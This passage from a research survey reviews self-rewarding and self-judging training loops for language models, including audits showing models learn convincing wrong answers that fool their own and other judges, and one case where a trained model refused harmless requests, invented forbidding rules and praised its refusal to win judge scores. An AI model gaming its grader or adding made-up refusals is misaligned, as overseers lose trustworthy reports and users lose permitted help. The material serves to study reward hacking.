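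The wording of the grading prompt greatly affected how often the model agreed with human rankings. Before any training on grading examples, the model ordered 65.1% of answer pairs the same way people had when it used the additive prompt, but only 26.6% when it used another five-point prompt, which described levels of quality instead of adding up points.

### What improved and what did not

| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
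|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 |
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs (%) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| GSM8K accuracy (%) | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 requests. GPT-4 compares the model's answer to each one with GPT-4 Turbo's, and the win rate is the share of comparisons the model wins. M3's win rate was about twice M1's. The Yuan team also compared answers to 50 requests themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and their preferences showed the same trend.

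The model improved much less as a judge. Training on human-derived grading examples had already raised its agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%, and self-rewarding added only three more points. These tests used answers written by people, whereas the loop depends on how well the model grades its own answers.

Length makes the win rates harder to interpret. M3's answers were more than twice as long as M1's, and language-model judges tend to favour long answers. That bias could have affected both the grades used for training and GPT-4's evaluations. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain, and they leave open whether reward hacking occurred.

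The model did not improve on AlpacaEval's mathematics and logical reasoning requests, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell slightly. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows, which is sharpening. The choice of requests may also have contributed, because Open Assistant contains relatively few reasoning problems.

Despite its name, the self-rewarding loop relied on other models. Llama 2-Chat, which wrote the requests, had been trained on a large set of human preferences. This help is probably replaceable, since the newly trained model wrote the requests in a further experiment. The outside help with early stopping matters more. Every 200 training steps, Anthropic's Claude 2 compared the latest version's answers to 253 requests with the previous version's, and the results determined when to stop training. An outside judge could therefore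 end a round before the model had trained too long on its own mistaken grades. GPT-4 affected only the final measurements, but it may share some of the training judge's biases.

Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off eventually, but two rounds were too few to test this.

### Why the training signal fades

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran plain self-rewarding for four rounds on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They had GPT-4o-mini grade the preferred and rejected answers from each round, so that changes in the model's own grading would not affect the comparison. The gap between the two grades shrank ninefold, and the model's internal representations of the two answers became much more alike.

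To see why this weakens training, let $y_w$ be the preferred answer to a request $x$, $y_l$ the rejected answer, and $\pi$ the model's probability of giving an answer. For one pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla L = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\beta$ is a constant, and $\hat r$ measures how much more strongly the model favours $y_w$ over $y_l$ than its frozen copy does. The function $\sigma$ turns this into a number between 0 and 1. At the start of a round the model and the copy are identical, so $\hat r$ is 0 and the first bracket is one half. The second bracket gives the direction of the update. If the answers are near-paraphrases, almost any change that makes one more likely also makes the other more likely, so the two terms nearly cancel. Wang, Wang and colleagues prove that the size of the second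 bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the model's representations of the two answers.

They conclude that the gradient vanishes and training collapses. A vanishing gradient would leave the model where it is, so it can explain a plateau but not a fall in performance. Their own run did not collapse. Its length-controlled win rate, a version of the AlpacaEval score that corrects for the advantage of long answers, rose in all four rounds, from 8.7% to 19.9%.

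Errors in the grades are a better explanation for a decline. Suppose the true quality of the four answers has standard deviation $s$, and the judge makes random errors with standard deviation $e$. If both are normally distributed, the expected difference in true quality between the highest- and lowest-graded answers is

$$2.06\,\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}},$$

where 2.06 is the expected range of four draws from a standard normal distribution. When $s=e$, the preferred answer really is better in about 90% of pairs. If the answers then become more alike and $s$ falls by a factor of 3.5, the expected difference falls ninefold, and the preferred answer is better in only about two thirds of pairs. The judge is no less accurate than before, but its errors now decide many more of the comparisons.

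A consistent bias, such as a preference for longer answers, is again worse than random errors, and it has more influence when the answers differ little in quality. Some optimisers, including AdamW, rescale updates according to the recent size of the gradient, so a weaker signal does not necessarily mean smaller changes to the model.

### Pairing answers from different stages of training

Temporal Self-Rewarding addresses this problem by taking rejected answers from an earlier model and preferred answers from a later one. For each request, the current model and the original fine-tuned model write seven answers each, and the current model grades all fourteen. The current model's highest-graded answer becomes the preferred one, and the lowest-graded of the fourteen becomes the rejected one. Training on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. If the current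 model grades any of these above the preferred answer, the highest-graded one replaces it. The current model then trains on the revised pairs.

Each round involves training two models, so Wang, Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of this method with four of plain self-rewarding. Llama 3.1 8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 27.9% with this method and 19.9% with plain self-rewarding. Most of the benefit came from the older model's answers, since a version without the future model reached 25.7% after four rounds. The advantage over plain self-rewarding was about 12 points for Qwen 2.5 7B, 3 points for Llama 3.1 70B and almost nothing for Llama 3.2 3B.

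But a wider gap doesn't correct the judge's biases. In one experiment, an outside judge, Auto-J 13B, did all the grading. In the second round, the ordinary win rate rose from 31.3% to 35.4%, while the length-controlled rate fell from 26.6% to 19.9%. The model still learned from the pairs, but much of what it learned was probably to write longer answers.

### Training the judge as well

Plain self-rewarding trains the model to answer requests but gives it no further examples of grading after the seed data. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) presents this as a major reason for the plateau and adds a third role, the meta-judge, which compares the model's own judgements.

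The experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each request, the model wrote seven answers and graded each one eleven times. The method trained the judge on the answer whose scores varied most. The model compared pairs of its judgements on that answer and chose which one applied the grading criteria better. It saw each pair in both orders to reduce preference for the first position. These comparisons gave every judgement an Elo score, and the best and worst judgements became a DPO pair. The model trained on these pairs together with the usual pairs of answers. To discourage long answers, the method also chose the shortest of the highly graded answers as the preferred one and the longest of the poorly graded answers as the rejected one.

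After four rounds with judge training, the length-controlled win rate had risen from 25.5% to 39.4%. Self-rewarding with the same control on length but no judge training reached 35.5%. The last round added 4.0 points with judge training and only 0.6 without it, so the method with judge training had not plateaued on this benchmark. Its scores rose more slowly on Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult requests, where they were 25.1%, 27.4%, 27.6% and 29.1% after successive rounds. Each score was uncertain by about two points in either direction, so the later gains may be partly noise.

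The evidence that the judge itself improved is mixed. After four rounds it agreed with GPT-4 on 57.4% of a fixed set of answer pairs, compared with 56.0% for the original model and 50% for guessing. In another test, each model picked its own best and worst answers and GPT-4 checked the choice. Judge training helped in the early rounds, but by the fourth, models trained with and without it both scored about 64%. Agreement with human rankings also rose at first, but the improvement did not last.

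Judge training stopped after two rounds because the meta-judge had become badly biased. When two judgements gave different scores, it chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Training on those choices taught the judge to give higher scores. Its average grade for answers from the original model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, even though that model had not changed. With most grades close to the maximum, the judge had less room to distinguish good answers from better ones. The bias towards the first position also grew, despite the precautions.

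Adding a meta-judge moves the problem from the judge to the meta-judge, which nothing checks. Grade inflation is related to a more serious failure, in which a judge accepts more wrong answers as training continues.

### Discounting inconsistent grades

*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) addressed unreliable grades more directly. If two answers are about equally good, a judge that has to choose between them may teach the model an arbitrary preference. CREAM compares the current model's ranking with the previous model's and trains less confidently when the rankings differ.

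CREAM rewards an answer by $\log\pi_t(y\mid x)-\log\pi_0(y\mid x)$, which measures how much more likely the current model is to give that answer than the original model was. It doesn't use written grades because its models, with about 7 billion parameters, were too weak to grade well in words, and training on such grades lowered performance from the first round.

Both models rank five answers to each request. Let $C$ be the share of answer pairs that they put in the same order, averaged over all requests. The loss combines the current model's preference with its reverse:

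$$L = C\,L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w \text{ preferred}) + (1-C)\,L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l \text{ preferred}).$$

Unlike ordinary DPO, this loss has a stopping point, because its gradient is zero when $\sigma(\hat r)=C$. If the rankings agree on 90% of pairs, training pushes the model only until it favours $y_w$ with an implied probability of 90%.

In a longer run on Llama-3, plain self-rewarding raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 80.2% to 81.0% in the first round, but accuracy then fell to 68.6% by the fifth. With CREAM, it peaked at 83.7% after three rounds and was still 82.7% after five. On GSM8K, plain self-rewarding lost 19 points over the whole run, while CREAM gained 4.

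On the weaker Llama-2, plain self-rewarding lowered accuracy from 49.4% to 40.1% in two rounds. CREAM raised it slightly, to 50.5%, while a version with an outside reward model and the benchmarks' correct labels reached 59.4%. Consistency can limit the damage from a poor judge, but it can't supply information that the judge lacks or detect a bias that both models share, since they would agree on the same mistake. In the last two rounds on Llama-3, $C$ was 0.89 and 0.81 while accuracy slowly declined.

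CREAM's first-round result fits poorly with the explanation for its success. $C$ was only 0.39, so the reversed preferences carried more weight than the original ones, yet average accuracy rose by 1.5 points. Perhaps the first rankings contained little useful information, or the gain came from something else in the training.

The next table compares the runs. "Start" is the fine-tuned model before any self-rewarding. The first five rows show AlpacaEval 2 win rates, which are length-controlled except in the first row, and the last two show average accuracy on CREAM's five benchmarks. Scores are comparable only between rows that share a model.

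| Method and model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding, Llama 2 70B | 9.9 | 15.4 | 20.4 | | | |
| Self-rewarding, Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7 | 13.3 | 17.0 | 17.5 | 19.9 | |
| Temporal Self-Rewarding, Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7 | 20.5 | 27.9 | | | |
| Self-rewarding with length control, Llama 3 8B | 25.5 | 26.9 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 35.5 | |
| Meta-Rewarding, Llama 3 8B | 25.5 | 27.9 | 32.7 | 35.5 | 39.4 | |
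| Self-rewarding, Llama-3 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 80.7 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 68.6 |
| CREAM, Llama-3 | 80.2 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 83.7 | 83.1 | 82.7 |

The only run in the table that collapsed is also the only plain self-rewarding run that continued for five rounds and the only one scored against known answers. It used log-probabilities instead of written grades, so it doesn't show that the other loops would have collapsed with more rounds, but it does make their short runs less reassuring.

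### A proof that the loop converges

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (January 2026), Fu, Wang and colleagues offer a more optimistic theory. They prove that iterative self-rewarding converges and that the influence of a poor starting model decays exponentially with the number of rounds. The result depends heavily on their choice of reward, $\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$, the model's own log-probability of an answer. An answer is rewarded more the likelier the model already was to give it, and the model writes no grades.

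Each round maximises this reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the current model. The exact solution multiplies the current probability of each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward, and rescales. Since $r$ is a log-probability, this gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

This is pure sharpening, and it has the same form as sampling at a low temperature. The model's most likely answer becomes even more likely. Suppose $\beta=1$ and the model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%. Each round squares the odds, so the first answer's share rises to 69%, 84% and then 96%. Over those three rounds, accuracy rises from 60% to 96% if the first answer is correct, but falls from 40% to 4% if the second is.

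The theorem covers both cases because it defines success as confidence. Let $y_T^*$ be the final model's favourite answer after $T$ rounds. With $n$ sampled pairs per round, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is

$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*\mid x)\le 1-\delta\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{1/\sqrt c\,+\,q^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\kappa_0}}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt n}, \qquad q=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sqrt{nc}}}.$$

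The left side is the share of requests on which the final model is not confident in its most likely answer. On the right, $\kappa_0$ measures how uncertain the starting model was. It is the average, over requests, of one divided by the probability that model gave its most likely answer. Because $q$ is less than 1, the term containing $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially as rounds are added.

The proof has several further assumptions:

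- The exact solution to each round's optimisation must be a model that training can actually produce.
- The probability of the favourite answer must never fall below some positive number $c$, on any request or in any round.
- The favourite must always lead the runner-up by a positive margin $\gamma$, measured in log-probability.
- The penalty $\beta$ must be small, at most about $1/\sqrt n$.

The general theorem applies to a finite set of possible models, and Fu and colleagues extend it to a simple linear model. They leave transformers, the networks used in modern language models, for future work.

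The claim that the effect of a poor start fades over the rounds is also weaker than it sounds. The minimum $c$ includes the starting model, so one divided by the probability of that model's most probable answer is at most $1/c$. The average of this reciprocal, $\kappa_0$, is therefore also at most $1/c$, and the decaying term is never larger than the $1/\sqrt c$ term added to it. Extra rounds can at most halve the bound. If the starting model gives even its most probable answer a very low probability, $c$ is tiny and the bound stays large however many rounds are run.

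This matters for answers of realistic length. If a model's most likely answer has 100 tokens and each has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003. With 5,000 pairs per round, $\gamma=1$ and $\delta=1/2$, the $1/\sqrt c$ term alone gives a bound of about 5.5. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the theorem would guarantee nothing here, at least before the omitted constants are included.

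The theory is consistent with both plateaus and collapse. Fu and colleagues point out that exponential decay would produce quick early gains that then level off, although the experiment they cite in support, by Yuan and colleagues, ended while the win rate was still rising. A model that becomes fully confident in its wrong answers has also converged in Fu and colleagues' sense, and in the exact version of the loop, further rounds would not change those answers.

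## A model learns to convince its own judge: the GSM8K audit

Most of the self-rewarding runs in the previous section used requests with no correct answer, so nobody could measure how often the model's grades were wrong. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (July 2026), Zhou ran a self-grading loop on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems with known answers. Zhou hid the answer key from the model and used it only to check the grades. Training raised the share of answers the model approved from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%.

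### The hidden-anchor audit

In each round, one model, usually Qwen3-4B, wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions. The same model then read each answer with its working and scored it from 0 to 1, with a score of at least 0.5 counting as acceptance. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same question and trained the model on the pairs with DPO, usually for two rounds.

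The "hidden anchor" is an exact-match check against the known answer to each test question. It never appeared in a prompt or in the training signal, so a rise in the judge's pass rate without a matching rise in accuracy must come from mistaken verdicts.

In the headline setting, Zhou deliberately suppressed the model's reasoning to create many errors without changing the task or the judge. The model's thinking mode was off, and it had to return a short structured record, with instructions that listed the final answer before the working. It got about 20% of the 1,319 test questions right this way, although it solves 93% when it can work them out first. The result therefore applies to models that are often wrong, and much less to a model that grades its own mathematics under normal conditions.

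Over three runs with different random seeds, the pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8% and accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. Zhou audited a five-round version on 128 test questions. The pass rate climbed to about 90% and stayed there, and accuracy still didn't change significantly.

Since one model both answers and judges, training could have made the judge more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou froze the original judge and had it score wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones. For the 8B model, the figures were 44% and 93%. So the answers themselves had become more convincing, and without padding. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training had a tidy structure and bad arithmetic, and were shorter on average than those it had accepted before.

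A control run used the same algorithm and data but rewarded exact matches with the correct answer. The gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, so DPO alone doesn't cause the inflation. But accuracy rose by only 3 points. Since the model gained little even from perfect feedback when it had no room to reason, the judge can't explain much of the flat accuracy in the main run.

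### The judge-truth gap and its bound

If $a$ is the model's accuracy, and TPR and FPR are again the rates at which the judge accepts correct and wrong answers, its pass rate is $p = a\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-a)\,\mathrm{FPR}$. Subtracting $a$ gives the judge-truth gap:

$$p-a = (1-a)\,\mathrm{FPR} \;-\; a\,(1-\mathrm{TPR}).$$

The first term is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, and the second is the share that are correct but rejected. Before training, $a$ was 0.209, TPR was 0.964 and FPR was 0.651:

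$$0.791\times 0.651 \;-\; 0.209\times 0.036 \;=\; 0.515-0.008 \;=\; 0.507.$$

The judge therefore overstated accuracy by 51 points before the loop started. Training raised FPR to 0.906 in the first seed and left TPR at 0.965, so almost all of the increase came from wrong answers. The average gap over the three seeds was 0.735.

Because FPR can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed $1-a$. This bound follows from the fact that a pass rate can't exceed 100%, so no result could falsify it, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. A version that uses accuracy before training could fail, because accuracy might fall during training. The bound is still useful for showing how much the loop can inflate the score.

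| Setting | Accuracy before training (%) | Largest possible gap (points) | Gap after training (points) | Wrong answers accepted after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 20.9 | 79.1 | 73.5 | 91 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 32.0 | 68.0 | 62.0 | 93 |
| Qwen3-4B, free to reason at length | 83.6 | 16.4 | 8.6 | 54 |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 89.3 | 10.7 | −4.1 | not reported |

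When the 4B model could reason at length, the gap was only 8.6 points in a single run on a variant of GSM8K. The judge still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, but the model gave far fewer of them. Accuracy can also be low when reasoning is not suppressed. Qwen3-1.7B, free to reason, solved about 30% of a set of recent programming problems and accepted 45% of its own wrong programs, so the gap was 27.5 points before any training.

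Accuracy didn't improve, even though the judge's $J$ started at 0.31 and Rad and colleagues' theory predicts progress for any positive $J$ when mistakes are random. This may be because many of the training pairs contained two wrong answers. At 21% accuracy, only 28% of the accepted answers were correct, while 97% of the rejected ones were wrong. If we drew one answer from each group at random, both would be wrong about 70% of the time, though the real share may differ because Zhou paired answers within a question. Training on a pair of wrong answers rewards whatever made one mistake look better than the other, without providing any information about the right answer.

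### Why other judges made the same mistakes

A model might learn to produce wrong answers that it scores highly because of quirks in its own weights. If so, an unrelated judge should catch the errors. To test this, Zhou had several other models score the same answers, without using their scores for training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
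| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65 | 91 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57 | 77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 | 57 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76 | 92 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three agreeing | 44 | 55 |

These figures come from the first seed, which was the mildest. Across all three seeds, the panel ended up accepting 65% of wrong answers.

Zhou's explanation is that every judge without an answer key scores how plausible an answer looks, and they mostly agree about what looks plausible. Let $s$ be an answer's plausibility and $q_i(s)$ the chance that judge $i$ accepts a wrong answer with that plausibility. If every $q_i$ rises with $s$, and the judges have nothing else in common, then

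$$\mathbb{E}\big[q_1(s)\,q_2(s)\,q_3(s)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[q_1(s)]\;\mathbb{E}[q_2(s)]\;\mathbb{E}[q_3(s)].$$

The left side is how often a unanimous panel accepts a wrong answer, and the right side is how often it would if the judges erred independently. Majority voting has the same weakness, because training that raises $s$ makes every judge more likely to accept a wrong answer.

After training, the panel accepted 55% of wrong answers, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have accepted 47%. Shared errors therefore made the panel worse, but most of its failure came from each judge having become more likely to accept wrong answers.

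Using the panel as the training signal made the problem worse. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge not used in training rose from 56% to 85%.

Newer and larger judges also share errors. A panel of $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$ carries about as much information as $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$ independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

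Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an even higher correlation, 0.56, among GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each was 91% to 93% accurate at choosing the better of two answers, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Their majority vote was still right 93% of the time. Correlated errors like these may do little harm on ordinary answers but a lot of harm once training optimizes for answers that trigger them.

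The search doesn't always succeed. When Zhou repeated the loop with Gemma-3-12B as both solver and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five seeds and didn't rise in the other two. Accuracy didn't change in any of the five.

### Answering before judging

Zhou told the judge to check more carefully by solving the problem itself and rejecting anything doubtful, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. In another version, the judge still saw the candidate answer but had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and it could accept only if they matched. It then accepted 1.2%. The test had only roughly 90 wrong answers, so these rates correspond to about 64 mistakes and one mistake.

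The second judge is safer because it can accept a wrong answer only by making exactly the same mistake itself. If its own answer doesn't depend on the candidate, then

$$\mathrm{FPR}\;\le\;1-\text{(the judge's own accuracy on these problems)}.$$

Qwen3-4B solves 93% of the problems, so the bound is 7%. The 71.9% rate is far higher, so Zhou concluded that seeing a finished answer biases the judge toward it, an effect known as anchoring. Hiding the candidate until the judge had solved the problem worked about as well as making the judge commit to an answer first. On the full test set, this judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones, both before and after training.

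The judge that answered first may have benefited from more room to reason as well as from less anchoring. The ordinary judging prompt already included an instruction to solve the problem independently, but it limited the output to 256 tokens and put the scores before the explanation. The judge that answered first got 97% of the problems right, so it presumably had room to work them out. The model it was judging lacked that room and got less than a third right. The judge wouldn't have this large advantage in a loop where both reason freely. Their errors would then be more alike, and Zhou acknowledges that strongly correlated errors weaken the protection.

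Training with the judge that solved the problem first prevented the inflation completely. Across three seeds, that judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Accuracy stayed flat here too, so the fix only corrected the score.

The judge also has to be able to solve the problem for this method to work. Zhou tested this on programming tasks by having a judge choose among 16 candidate programs, where scores can inflate without any retraining. When an 8B judge wrote its own program first, the gap between its approval of the chosen programs and their real success fell from 38 to 23 points. With a 1.7B judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points. The method also needs a final answer that a program can compare, which an essay doesn't have.

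This limits how much the remedy can help self-improvement. In amplification terms, the judge is the model with extra computation and the solver is the model without it. The judge can pass on what it can already work out, but on problems it cannot solve, it has no reliable answer to compare with the solver's.

### Longer training and a few known answers

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) found that a model which reasons at length wasn't safe when they trained it for much longer than Zhou did. Zhou's results alone might suggest that such a model is fairly safe.

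The experiment started with Qwen3-4B-Base, which generated step-by-step solutions to GSM8K problems. The same model then received each solution with the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log-probability it assigned to "Yes". The reinforcement learning used six solutions per problem, and each training step updated the judge along with the solver.

At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as fast as in a run that used the true answers. Some of this gain probably came from learning the required answer format. But with much longer training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, and in them the model repeated its answers and asserted that its conclusion was the only logical one.

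In one example, a customer has ordered \$15 of food and needs to reach \$18 for free delivery, so the correct answer is 3. The model gave the answer 12 before any working, stated the current total as \$18, and then wrote $18-18+12=12$.

High accuracy therefore protects less than Zhou's bound might suggest. At 90% accuracy the gap can't exceed 10 points, but if training starts to replace correct answers with convincing wrong ones, accuracy falls and the gap can grow past that limit. Zhou's run with free reasoning was probably too short to show a collapse this late.

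Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the verdicts of four models. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed. Showing the judge the correct answers to a small share of the training problems did help. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge was shown answers to 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly with 1%.

It is surprising that 1% was enough. The paper suggests that the problems with known answers anchor the judge's standard of correctness. The form of the reward, the log-probability of "Yes", may also matter. If a more persuasive style raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99, the reward rises by about 0.1. If the judge can see the correct answer and gives a wrong solution a probability of 0.01, that solution scores 4.6 below a correct one at 0.99. One such problem has as much effect as nearly fifty small gains in persuasiveness. A reward of 1 or 0 wouldn't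 have this property, so loops that use one may need more known answers.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty graders, also found that a little outside checking recovers most of the loss. It concludes that the harm depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the model can find an error and reproduce it. The evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics.

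### Larger judges and open-ended writing

A larger judge that doesn't change during training can work well, at least for a while. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics with a frozen judge of about 26 billion parameters, built by their employer, FuturixAI. The judge was not given the correct answers, but they had calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from other models so that answers it rated 80% likely to be correct would be correct about 80% of the time. After 100 training steps, accuracy had risen from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for training on the true answers and 72.8% for random rewards. The judge's average score never exceeded the real accuracy.

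On problems that the small model usually failed, the judge became overconfident. It gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. Zhou's bound also allows the most inflation on these problems.

A model may need more than 100 steps to find a judge's weaknesses. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models for up to 1,200 steps on general requests. The judges were separate Qwen3 models that imitated a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which also served as the independent check. Judges that scored without reasoning first failed in the familiar way at every size from 1.7B to 14B, though the larger ones failed later.

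The larger model's ratings also rose with judges that reasoned before scoring, but at least some of the apparent improvement came from tricking the judges. Liu and colleagues read the answers of a Llama-3.1-8B model trained this way and found that it refused harmless requests, invented rules that forbade them, and added text praising the refusal. Its scores had climbed rapidly after about 700 to 1,000 steps. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred this model's output to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time, which placed the model above Gemini 2.5.

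Exploits don't always transfer this well. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained against a 3B judge learned to write very long replies and to repeat earlier turns of the conversation, but these tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that a stronger judge clearly helped. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on open-ended medical and scientific questions, each with a rubric listing what a good answer should contain. At each checkpoint, they took the rubric items that the judge had just started giving credit for and measured the share that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one, gpt-oss-120b.

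Even so, the model trained with the stronger judge gave worse medical answers when they were compared without the rubrics. The three reference models preferred its answers on 86% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for including something, and very little penalised false or irrelevant claims. A more accurate judge can't correct this, because the stronger judge was already applying the rubric largely as written.

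## Rewarding agreement with the majority answer

A loop can count votes instead of using a judge. When a model attempts the same mathematics problem many times, its wrong answers tend to differ from one another while its correct answers match, so its most common answer is right more often than a single attempt. The loop can treat that answer as correct, which makes it a pseudo-label. Researchers call it the majority answer even when it has well under half the votes. Like the judge that answers first, voting requires final answers that a program can compare.

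### SRT and TTRL

Two groups published nearly the same method about a month apart. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) call their version Self-Rewarded Training (SRT). At every training step, the model writes 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. A program takes the most common final answer to each problem as the pseudo-label, then gives a reward of 1 to solutions that end in that answer and 0 to the rest. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded solutions more likely. Since sampling, voting and training happen at every step, these experiments count training steps instead of rounds.

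Shafayat's team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems without their answers, then tested it on new problems from AIME and AMC, two American school competitions. At first, accuracy rose about as fast as it did with training on the true answers. It also reached about the same peak with two of the training sets, 12,000 problems from MATH and 919 old AIME problems. With the third, a harder set of about 17,400 competition problems called DAPO, accuracy roughly doubled, peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while accuracy with training on the true answers kept rising gradually.

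When the model collapsed, its reward and its KL divergence from the original model suddenly jumped. After 1,200 steps it answered 1 to every question. One question asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5. The correct answer is 8, but the model wrote "espionage" and then 1. The text before the final answer had become almost random, presumably because the reward depended only on the final answer. Entropy can therefore be a misleading warning sign, because the entropy of the text was high while that of the final answers had fallen to almost zero. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO.

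*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea through test-time reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on the test questions themselves without access to their answers. For each question, the method takes the majority answer from 64 solutions and trains the model on 32 of those solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

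The model needs some initial ability at the task. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), 30 steps of TTRL raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.3 points, but raised its score on SynLogic by only 0.3 points, from 1.5%.

### Why one answer to every question earns full reward

Let $p(a\mid x)$ be the share of the model's solutions to question $x$ that end in answer $a$. With many votes, the answer with the largest share wins, so the average reward on that question is

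$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid x]=\max_a\,p(a\mid x)\;\le\;1.$$

The reward reaches 1 once the model always gives the same answer to $x$. A model that reliably solves every problem earns full reward, but so does a model that answers "1" to every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that we should expect training to find the second solution when it is easier to learn. It is clearly easier on hard problems, because the model can ignore the question.

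Although each question has its own vote, training still reaches this outcome because all the questions share one set of weights, according to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026). A parameter that shifts every answer in the same direction, such as one that controls a general preference for the answer 1, receives the training signal from every question, while a parameter that matters for only one question receives only that question's signal.

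Suppose there are 100 problems, and the majority answer to each has a 40% share. On ten of them that answer is 1, and on the other 90 the answer 1 has a 2% share. With the labels held fixed, a slightly stronger preference for 1 changes the average reward on each problem in proportion to the share of 1 times the difference between its reward and the average reward:

$$10\times 0.4\,(1-0.4)\;+\;90\times 0.02\,(0-0.4)\;=\;2.4-0.72\;=\;1.68.$$

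The total is positive, so training strengthens the preference. The total is seven times the 0.24 that a parameter specific to one of the ten problems would receive, and with 1,000 problems in the same proportions it would be seventy times. As the preference grows, 1 becomes the majority answer to more problems, which then reinforce the preference too. Unlike voting, training on true answers counteracts this growth, because the more often the model wrongly answers 1 to a problem, the more strongly that problem weakens the preference.

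In the paper's experiments, removing this shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) gives a similar explanation and proposes blocking updates on the final-answer tokens, so that training reinforces only the reasoning that led to the answer.

### An update that multiplies the odds

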